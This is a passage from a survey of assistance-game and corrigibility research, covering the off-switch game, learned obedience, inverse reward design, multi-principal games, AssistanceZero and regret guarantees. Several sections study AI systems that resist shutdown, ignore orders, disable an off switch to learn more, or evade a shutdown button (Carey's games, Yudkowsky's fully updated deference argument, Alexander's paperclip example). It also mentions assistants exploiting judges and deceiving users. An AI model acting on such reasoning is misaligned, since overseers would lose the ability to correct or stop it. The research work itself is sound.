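When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A certain robot has nothing to gain from a perfect owner and something to lose from anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved this as a corollary. (Their formula has its two cases the wrong way round, but the conclusion holds once they are switched.)

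The researchers accepted that deference is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the same balance becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot\pi] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

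Here $\pi$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and $\dot\pi$ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human overrules it more often when it is wrong, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

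Making the robot as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety can leave its owner worse off. Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence and the owner errs 20% of the time. Acting is worth 8 and waiting 7. If the designer programs the robot to be only 70% confident, it waits, and the owner loses a point on average. The loss was larger in simulations with several possible actions, because a very uncertain robot also chooses badly which action to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes choosing the right level of uncertainty as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain keeps handing decisions back and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

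### Should robots be obedient?

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In practice, a robot would have to learn from people's behavior what they want, and its uncertainty would shrink as it learned. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens to obedience as the robot learns.

In their model, the human orders the robot to take one of ten actions in each round, and the robot decides whether to comply. Each action has ten features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. Only the human knows the weights, θ, and the human sometimes gives a poor order. In the simulations, the researchers drew the weights and features at random. They measured *obedience*, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns over a robot that follows every order.

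Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that has a correct model and picks the action with the highest expected value given all past orders never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. Both robots get the same reward in any round where they follow the order, so the advantage can come only from disobedience. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the first robot learns θ, it gets closer to following only the orders that are best. A less rational human leaves more room to improve on obedience in the long run, but also gives noisier evidence, so the improvement takes longer.

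The advantage can turn into a loss when the robot's model omits something the owner cares about. Suppose the robot considers only speed and tidiness, and three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No set of weights makes the middle action the best. If the owner orders that action because it is quiet, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and disobey, however often the owner repeats it. In the simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the full advantage. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err on the side of including extra features.

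Milli and colleagues also found that a simpler learning method, *maximum likelihood*, has two guarantees that the theoretically optimal method lacks. It picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable and ignores the robot's prior. After one order, these are weights that make that order the best choice, if any such weights exist. The robot therefore obeys the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would. A wrong assumption about how often the human errs also doesn't change the robot's behavior, because it multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

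This gives the robot a way to check its own model. It obeys ten orders, then works out whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If the model has the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing a feature and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

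No people took part, and the trade-off follows largely from the definitions. The practical lesson comes from the errors in the model. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

In the 2020 progress report, Russell and the CHAI staff drew a gloomier conclusion from the same trade-off. If a machine performs best when it sometimes ignores instructions, economic pressure for performance will tend to produce machines that do so.

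### When the programmers have made a mistake

The proof that waiting is never worse uses the robot's own beliefs about $U$. If those beliefs are wrong, the robot can satisfy every step of the proof and still make the wrong choice. Suppose the owner errs 5% of the time and the papers really have a 30% chance of being important, but a programming error makes the robot 99% sure they are junk. It calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it throws the papers away, even though acting is actually worth 4 and waiting 6.5.

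Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of games around such errors, with support from MIRI. In the basic game, a risky action has a true value of $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1. The human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54. Because both are greater than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

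In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50 points. Even if the human scored the maximum of 2 in every other game, the average would be $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 points from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. The robot can learn something about θ from an order to shut down, but no value of θ would give it a reason to obey.

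Carey then tried three obvious fixes. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works, the faulty version will do so. If the robot instead gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it works properly, and the game is worth 0. Simple utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the robot benefits slightly, for instance by finding a use for the button's parts.

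Checks such as the one with the ten orders do not remove the problem. Carey imagined a robot whose programmers have mistakenly given the same label to two actions, one better than the other. Each time the human chooses the better action, the robot records a correct prediction. It passes the test with a perfect score and then performs the worse action forever, so if the better action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

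These games prove that some errors in the reward function or the prior remove the incentive to obey, but not how common such errors would be, and a reversed sign is an especially bad error. Still, people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, so a guarantee that requires everything else to be right is of little use as a last resort. Carey recommended a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if the prior or the reward function were badly wrong. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

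Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had themselves listed misspecification as a subject for future work, and the center later accepted Carey's main point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which CHAI counted among its own research, cites his result without disputing it. In that year's progress report, Russell and the staff called the off-switch game a "partial solution". They wrote that a machine with a misspecified prior can wrongly conclude that it already knows people's preferences perfectly, and then resist shutdown. They argued that the off-switch paper had still "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to discuss by stating its assumptions.

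*Corrigibility Transformation* is closer to Carey's recommendation. It proposes modifying whatever goal a machine has so that the machine accepts shutdown and changes to its goal. This approach therefore does not rely on the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

### A machine that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors called this an important limitation. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

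Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this his main argument against using uncertainty to get corrigibility. He calls it the problem of *fully updated deference* and explains it in *updated deference*, an online article from around 2017. A machine that defers because people know something it doesn't would usually do even better by finding out what they know. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. A sufficiently intelligent machine can foresee this, so it may resist shutdown now to be around later.

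In the earlier example, suppose the robot can disable its switch and investigate until it knows whether the papers are junk. If investigating reduces the payoff by $c$ points, it is worth $7 - c$, while waiting for the owner is worth $7 - 10e$. The robot therefore prefers to investigate whenever $c$ is less than $10e$. If the owner errs 10% of the time, any investigation that loses less than 1 point is better than deference.

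If the robot's model is right, the owner is also better off. The disagreement is therefore about what happens when the robot has learned everything its model allows and is still wrong about what people want. Yudkowsky considered making the machine believe that it can't learn the answer from human behavior. But then it would have no reason to think that people would do better if they took over, and so no reason to defer to them. If no evidence can resolve a machine's uncertainty, it acts on the average of the objectives it considers possible, as if that average were a fixed objective.

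The blogger Scott Alexander gave a simpler version in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). A machine thinks that people want the universe filled with one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. This rules out blue, but the machine can't tell which of the other two is right. It has a reason to allow the shutdown, because people will then pursue what they really want, which may well serve the machine's true target better than a guess would. But it could do better still by its own standards if it fought off the programmer, found out that people's favorite color is red, and made red paperclips, which would be a disaster for everyone else.

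Alexander published replies from Russell and responses from Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the machine in the example is certain of something absurd, which could happen only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. With a reasonable prior, he argued, the machine never becomes completely certain, and it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the plan of observing first. He saw no problem if continued observation is guaranteed to be harmless. If observation might do harm, for example because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine should ask before it continues.

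Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expected that average to be far from human values for any learning rule that anyone knows how to write down. If someone found a rule that led to the right values, the machine would be safe to leave in charge, but people still could not correct it if they had made an error in the rule.

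Russell thought it would be enough for the machine's prior to include something close to people's true preferences. If the prior excludes the true preferences but includes a version that is 0.1% different, meaning that people get at least 99.9% of the best possible result, they would still do far better than on their own. This is true, but he defined the difference by the result. The two sides dispute whether a nearly correct description of what people want leads to a nearly ideal result, and the opiates example was meant to show that it need not.

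Alexander concluded that Russell's argument holds unless the machine can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's does. Carey's games and CHAI's 2020 statement establish that some errors do produce such a model, but they leave open whether designers could choose a prior broad enough to avoid those errors. Russell also defended learning values as real progress, comparing it to replacing a guess at the square root of a huge number with a proven algorithm, which does more than move the problem somewhere else. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them, but said that nobody has the rule.

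### When the machine knows things that people don't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows $U$. But the cases that worry people most involve machines that know more about the world than their users do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), by a CHAI group that included Russell, keeps the shared payoff and the perfectly rational human but lets each player see only part of the situation.

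In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
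| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. With version 1.0 it is worth −1 on average, so the user switches the assistant off, and with version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the user lets it go ahead. The overall average is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The user then knows that a question means modern code, and allows it only on version 2.0. The average rises to

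$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = 1.75$$

This is the best the two can do, so an assistant should sometimes act without asking, even if it shares the user's goals exactly and the user never makes mistakes.

Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if the user already knows everything relevant that the assistant has seen. This extends the original theorem to users who do not know everything. If instead the assistant has seen everything relevant that the user knows, it never needs to defer. An assistant that can send enough messages to report all it has seen can also always defer without loss. In the file example, an assistant that named the type of code would let the user choose correctly every time, for an average of 2.

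Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, the user at first sees only whether the system is version 1 or version 2, and the assistant always waits. When the user can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user loses control over half the cases. Partial communication can also reduce deference, and Garber and colleagues constructed games in which one extra message makes an assistant that always waited almost never wait. They also found that an assistant may defer less when it has less information itself.

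The examples prove that these effects can occur, but Garber and colleagues left open how often they would arise in real systems. In every example, avoiding shutdown is also good for the user if the payoffs are right. The researchers were concerned that a payoff function may leave out part of what a person wants, such as being asked. They assumed a single round and no penalty for asking questions. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had already shown that the original result also requires asking to carry no penalty. In the example with the papers, a robot with a perfect owner stops asking if the penalty is more than 3 points, and a robot that is 99% confident stops if it is more than 0.1 points.

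*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the same game but does not rely on a shared payoff alone to make the machine corrigible. It specifies a small set of separate utilities for the machine, with a formal test of whether the off switch still works, and proves that these guarantee corrigibility in the adapted game.

### Corrigibility without a switch

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac used "corrigible" to mean that a person can steer their pragmatic robot toward any goal on its list, regardless of its initial beliefs. Their model has no off switch. They proved one result about the limits of a literal robot and another about when a pragmatic robot overcomes them.

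The first result generalizes the block game, in which a literal robot with less than one-third confidence in shape A could not be talked out of shape B. Suppose a person's goal allows $k$ equally good first moves, and a rival goal allows those same moves and possibly others, $m$ in all. If the robot starts with confidence $b$ in the person's goal, then even after watching a perfectly rational person make one of those moves, its confidence is only

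$$\frac{mb}{mb + k(1-b)}$$

This stays below one half whenever $b$ is less than $k/(k+m)$. With one good move for shape A and two for shape B, the threshold is one third. If $k$ and $m$ are equal, the robot learns nothing from the move. The limit comes from the overlap between the goals, so a more rational person can't raise it.

The second result is the theorem that one round of reasoning is enough to solve any game with a free signal for every goal. In these games, the person and the robot do as well as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. A program can check whether a game has these signals in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, which is fast enough to do while a robot is working.

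The proof assumes that people are perfectly rational, and the signal can be weak when they make some errors. In the block game, if the robot starts out less than one-third confident in A, a block at the side remains a clear request for A only if the person's reliability grows exponentially with the literal robot's, meaning the robot they imagine teaching. The theorem also assumes that the person's goal is on the robot's list. Someone who wants a third shape can't get it from either robot, and in the model they can't stop the robot from building one of the other two.

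## Extending the model and solving it at larger scale

The CIRL game has one human, who knows exactly what they want and shows it through actions that the robot watches. From 2017 on, CHAI researchers relaxed these assumptions, usually one per paper. Researchers extended the off-switch game in the same way. For example, Garber and colleagues let each player see only part of the situation.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the human write down a reward function, which may be wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still finding out what they like. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), the robot hasn't seen anyone act, but it can learn what people want from how they have left their surroundings. *Multi-Principal Assistance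 Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when one robot serves several people.

| Paper | Assumption it relaxed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | People show what they want by acting | A robot that treats a written reward function as evidence can avoid hazards that its designer forgot |
| Chan and colleagues, 2019 | The human knows θ | If the person suggests the best option more often than any other, a robot that follows the most common suggestion has a limited total loss, however long the game lasts |
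| Shah and colleagues, 2019 | The robot sees the human act | The state of a place where people live is itself evidence of what they want |
| Fickinger and colleagues, 2020 | There is only one human | People can gain by misrepresenting what they want, but less so when their demonstrations have real consequences for them |

### A reward function as evidence

In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and deducts points for crossing grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through the lava.

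Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a reward function tells the robot what its designer wants only in the kind of place the designer had in mind. They used the Boltzmann model again, but here the person chooses which reward function to write:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

The weights $w^*$ say how much Alice really values each feature of the world, and $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote down. $\tilde M$ is the environment she had in mind. $\tilde\phi$ is the average total of each feature when a robot follows $\tilde w$ in that environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

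$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

Here $P(w^*)$ is the prior, and $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written.

Suppose the map Alice has in mind has one square of grass, which the robot can cross or go around. The true value to her of crossing it is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and she can write either number. She writes −1, so the robot goes around. With β = 2, an Alice who dislikes grass would write −1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, and an Alice who likes grass would write it with probability $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$. The robot is now 88% confident that she dislikes grass.

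Alice's map has no lava, so the robot won't touch lava there whatever reward function she writes. She is therefore just as likely to leave lava out of her reward function if she would hate to lose her robot in it as if she wouldn't mind. If the robot started out 50% confident that lava is harmful, it remains 50% confident.

This doubt does not change the behavior of a robot that maximizes the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample reward functions from its belief and pick the path with the best worst-case score, taking the worst case separately at each step.

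A cautious planner of this kind needs a reference point because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks safest, even though it makes no difference to a robot that maximizes average reward. The average behavior on the training map worked best of the reference points the researchers tried. With this reference point, an uncertain robot tends to do what it would have done in familiar surroundings.

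Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly is also difficult, because it requires working out how a robot would behave under every possible reward function. The researchers used two approximations. One takes a sample of reward functions, and the other runs ordinary IRL, as though Alice had demonstrated the behavior that her reward function produces.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grids where the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot could recognize lava but had learned nothing about its value. In another, two sensors had always agreed during training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In both cases, robots that treated the reward function as evidence ended up in lava less often than robots that took it literally.

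A harder version gave the robot 50 numbers for each square and no lava detector. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All the robots did much worse when a program first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the reward function literally did worse because the program sometimes labeled lava as a target. For robots that treated it as evidence, it was harder to infer which weights the designer might have meant, because the labels did not depend on the 50 numbers in a simple, additive way. No people took part in these experiments, and in the simpler versions the researchers drew the designer's reward function at random.

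The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected a robot to eventually need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. They also acknowledged that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward function. Carey's examples of robots that ignore the off switch rely on the same weakness.

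### Learning while helping

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* interprets its instructions once and then acts. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, follows a similar order. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. After the learning phase, the system optimizes a fixed objective, as in Russell's standard model.

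Rohin Shah and nine co-authors, including Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, compared this order with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper with showing that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward-learning methods. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits it with showing that if the human's way of behaving is fixed, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a POMDP with the human as part of the environment.

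The advantage follows from the definition of the game. An assistant can learn first and act afterwards, so the best assistant does at least as well as the best system that must work in that order. It can do better when some useful work does not depend on what it has yet to learn.

Suppose guests arrive in an hour and the owner of the cleaning robot is out for the first half hour. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can do nothing until the owner returns. An assistant can wash the pans, which both kinds of owner want done, and ask about the rest later. If there is no longer time for a thorough clean when the owner gets home, the assistant doesn't need to ask, since the answer wouldn't change what it does. If the owner starts wiping a shelf, the assistant can also use that as evidence of what the owner wants.

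An assistant of this kind has to plan for what it might learn later, which takes far more computation. It also depends more on its model of people, because it uses the model throughout the task to interpret what they do.

### Several people and a reason to exaggerate

In an assistance game with one human, the human and the robot want the same thing, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot. Fickinger and colleagues studied games with several humans, in which the robot tries to maximize some combination of everyone's payoffs, such as their sum, while each person cares only about their own.

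Suppose two people each demonstrate a temperature for their office, and the robot sets the thermostat to the average. Ann wants 20 degrees and Ben demonstrates 16. If Ann demonstrates 20, the office will be at 18 degrees, but if she demonstrates 24, it will be at the 20 degrees she wants.

Fickinger and colleagues found the same kind of exaggeration in a grid world with three features. The robot pooled one demonstration from each of two simulated people, inferred a single reward function by maximum-entropy IRL, and acted on it. One person's weights on the three features were 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest demonstration worked best for this person when the other valued only the first feature, but a path that misrepresented this person's preferences worked better when the other valued only the third. As in the thermostat example, the program found this path by targeting twice the person's own ideal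 minus what the other person had shown.

No way of combining demonstrations can remove the problem entirely. Fickinger and colleagues looked for robots that give every person a strategy that is best no matter what the others do. They adapted a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If the demonstrations themselves matter little compared with what the robot does later, only two kinds of deterministic robot have this property. One can only choose between two courses of action, and the other lets a single person decide. Robots that choose partly at random have this property only if they are mixtures of similar kinds.

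Lying becomes expensive when people have to live with what they demonstrate. In another of the paper's models, each person operates the robot for $T$ turns, choosing an option each time and getting its payoff, and the robot then makes one choice for everyone. Let $R^*$ be a person's payoff from their favorite option and Δ the gap between that and their next best. Someone who is honest in only a share γ of their turns loses at least $(1-\gamma)T\Delta$. The most they can gain from the robot's choice is $R^*$, so lying that often can't pay if

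$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\Delta}$$

For example, if the favorite option is worth 0.6 and the next best 0.5, a person who lies at least half the time is certain to end up worse off once everyone has more than 12 turns. The robot can therefore use a simple voting rule, counting the option each person chose most often as that person's vote and picking the option with the most votes. Someone would have to lie at least half the time to cast a false vote.

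The result depends on the robot making only one choice at the end. If it made 1,000 choices, the possible gain from lying would be 1,000 times as large, and by the same reasoning each person would need more than 12,000 turns. During those turns, people would be choosing for themselves and the robot would not be serving the group. With one turn each, the benefit is smaller. For three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that one-ninth of the possible combinations of preferences are open to manipulation when people announce their votes but not when they demonstrate them.

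Even when people choose honestly, the robot may not learn how strong their preferences are. Suppose two people value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always chooses their favorite, the robot sees two votes for A and one for B, so it picks A, for a total payoff of 1.02, although B would give 1.98. Fickinger and colleagues proved that losses of this kind can grow in proportion to the length of the game, whereas with one perfectly rational human the robot loses nothing once it has seen the favorite option.

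They proposed a remedy in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not made it before. This gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking, one option at a time. The ranking doesn't show how strongly they prefer one option to another, so the robot's choice can still fall short of the best one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

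### Building houses with 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans

Apart from the multi-person work, most research on solving assistance games involved very small problems. Most earlier studies used small grids and tasks such as collecting lemons, and Laidlaw and colleagues counted about ten or fewer possible reward functions in them. Malik and colleagues' faster method could handle many world states, but it still had to consider each possible θ separately. A realistic task has far more possible goals than any program can list. The robot also needs a good model of how people will react to it, and most models in these studies came from theory rather than from watching people.

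Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell and Dragan, created a much larger test based on the video game *Minecraft*. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, using ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see a transparent blueprint of the house. There are about 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions at each step, though many are not allowed at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point otherwise. The houses came from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

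The researchers first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common way of training a neural network by trial and error. The standard version learned to build essentially nothing. The reward depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, which made it hard for the network to learn which of its own actions had helped. Early in training, it learned most clearly that placing a block is usually a mistake. The best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house, and to get that result the researchers had to reward it for its own blocks rather than for the joint result. They warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant with that reward might stop the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

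The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero looks ahead using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many sequences of moves and focuses on the promising ones. This requires predicting what each move leads to and evaluating the result. But in an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal that the assistant can't see.

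AssistanceZero uses a neural network that remembers the game so far and produces four outputs:

- which actions the assistant should consider
- how much reward to expect from here on
- what the person is likely to do next
- how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house.

In each simulation, the program chooses an action for the assistant, draws one for the person from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward as an average over the possible goals:

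$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after both have acted. The program does not need to list 10<sup>400</sup> houses, because it predicts each location separately. If it assigns a 70% probability to an empty spot needing stone, placing stone there has an expected value of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points.

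After many simulations, the program favors the action it has explored most. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the rewards, human actions and blueprints from the practice games. Without the network's memory, the assistant was no help at all.

The practice partner was a simulated person, and the researchers compared eight ways of building one. They recorded five people playing 18 games, and an experienced player helped in half of the games.

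| Simulated person | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 96% | 100% |
| Imitates recorded games | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational model built far too fast and was the worst at predicting what people would do next. Assistants trained with it, or with a player that simply tried to win, helped the least. The combination of imitation and planning worked best, so the researchers used it in the rest of the study.

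### Comparisons with other training methods

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. For the first, they had a simulated person build houses in 10,000 games and trained a network to predict the moves without seeing the blueprint. This resembles a code-completion tool, which acts when it is confident about what the user will do next. For the second, they trained the same network further to imitate the expert helper, as AI companies do with answers written by people. The results with the simulated person were:

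| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates the expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The AssistanceZero assistant saved the person 66 actions, and the others saved about five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assistant that imitated the expert helper, because it learned from only nine games by one expert, and AI companies can afford far more examples.

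Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built one house five times, once for practice and then in varying order: alone, with the assistant trained on the expert's games, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the other program and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

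Participants particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest, although nobody had programmed it to do this. It also started on jobs that required little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once it had seen the outline.

This is good evidence that an assistance game with a huge number of goals can produce a useful assistant. But as in the robot arm experiment, the researchers gave people a goal instead of finding out what they privately wanted. The trainers also knew every blueprint in the practice games, so they could show the network the right answer afterwards, which isn't possible for most human preferences because there is no record of the right answer.

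### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in practice, but nobody has proved how close it comes to the best possible assistant. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, another Berkeley group that included Russell, studied performance guarantees.

In their game, the human and the assistant meet in $T$ separate rounds. In each one, the human sees the current θ and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*:

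$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the whole game, and $r_t$ is what the players earned in round $t$. The number α sets how well the players must do compared with that pair, and with α = 1 they must match its earnings.

With only six values of θ and ten actions for each player, there are $10^6 \times 10^{10} = 10^{16}$ possible pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoided searching through them by treating the problem as choosing a menu. Each item on the menu is a human action with the response it will get, and no action can appear twice with different responses. A new item adds less value when the menu is already good, a property called *submodularity*. Efficient methods for choosing such menus can guarantee at least $1 - 1/e$, or about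 63%, of the best possible value.

The players' average reward per round eventually reaches at least this share of what the best pair would have earned. Over $T$ rounds, total regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, and cutting it by a factor of ten can take 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree at the start how sequences of human actions map to assistant policies, regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, and 100 times as many rounds are enough for the same reduction. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above $1 - 1/e$ unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. This limit applies to guarantees that hold for every game, and an algorithm may do much better in a particular one.

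The guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm. After each round, this algorithm computes a good pair of policies from all past values of θ, and the human plays their half of the pair. The pair rarely changes, which gives the assistant time to catch up. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods that adapt quickly. Real people do not choose their actions this way, so the theorem leaves open the old problem of how a person and a machine come to share a code.

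The assistant also sees the reward after each round, unlike the robot in the original CIRL game. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn. The restriction excludes Russell's social media example, in which the software changes what its users like.

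### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how developers could train a chatbot with an assistance game instead of RLHF. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person who wants that task done. Another would read the description and, at the end of the conversation, judge whether the assistant had done it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because only the final result would count. It would also gain less from deceiving the user, because the judge would not rely on the user's opinion. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests the user never sees, so the assistant would benefit from fixing bugs the user had missed.

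The researchers did not build such a system. Their *Minecraft* assistant used no language, and they did not test whether it would deceive anyone. They also left out a full RLHF baseline, partly because a person can't easily say whether one step left was better than one step up. The plan would shift part of the original problem to the judge, since an assistant can learn to exploit a judge that accepts bad work. Good performance in training also does not show that a language model remains uncertain about what the user wants. AssistanceZero has a separate output for its beliefs about the goal, but a language model trained in the same game might learn habits that merely earn a high score.

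*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) used the game to decide when an existing language model should ask a question. Its system, REVOIR, has the model suggest several things the user might mean and estimate how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

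For example, if the cleaning robot is 60% confident that its owner prefers speed, acting at once is worth 6 points and acting after an answer is worth 9.2, so the robot should ask if the question bothers the owner by less than 3.2 points. But suppose the owner can easily correct the robot, and a wrong first attempt does no harm. The robot can then do the quick job and clean thoroughly if the owner complains, which also earns 9.2 points before subtracting the owner's annoyance at complaining. Only 40% of owners will need to complain, whereas a question bothers everyone, so if answering and complaining are equally annoying, the robot should act first.

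REVOIR made this adjustment in a test with ambiguous questions. When simulated users could correct its answers, it needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as they reasoned more, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider what the user meant.

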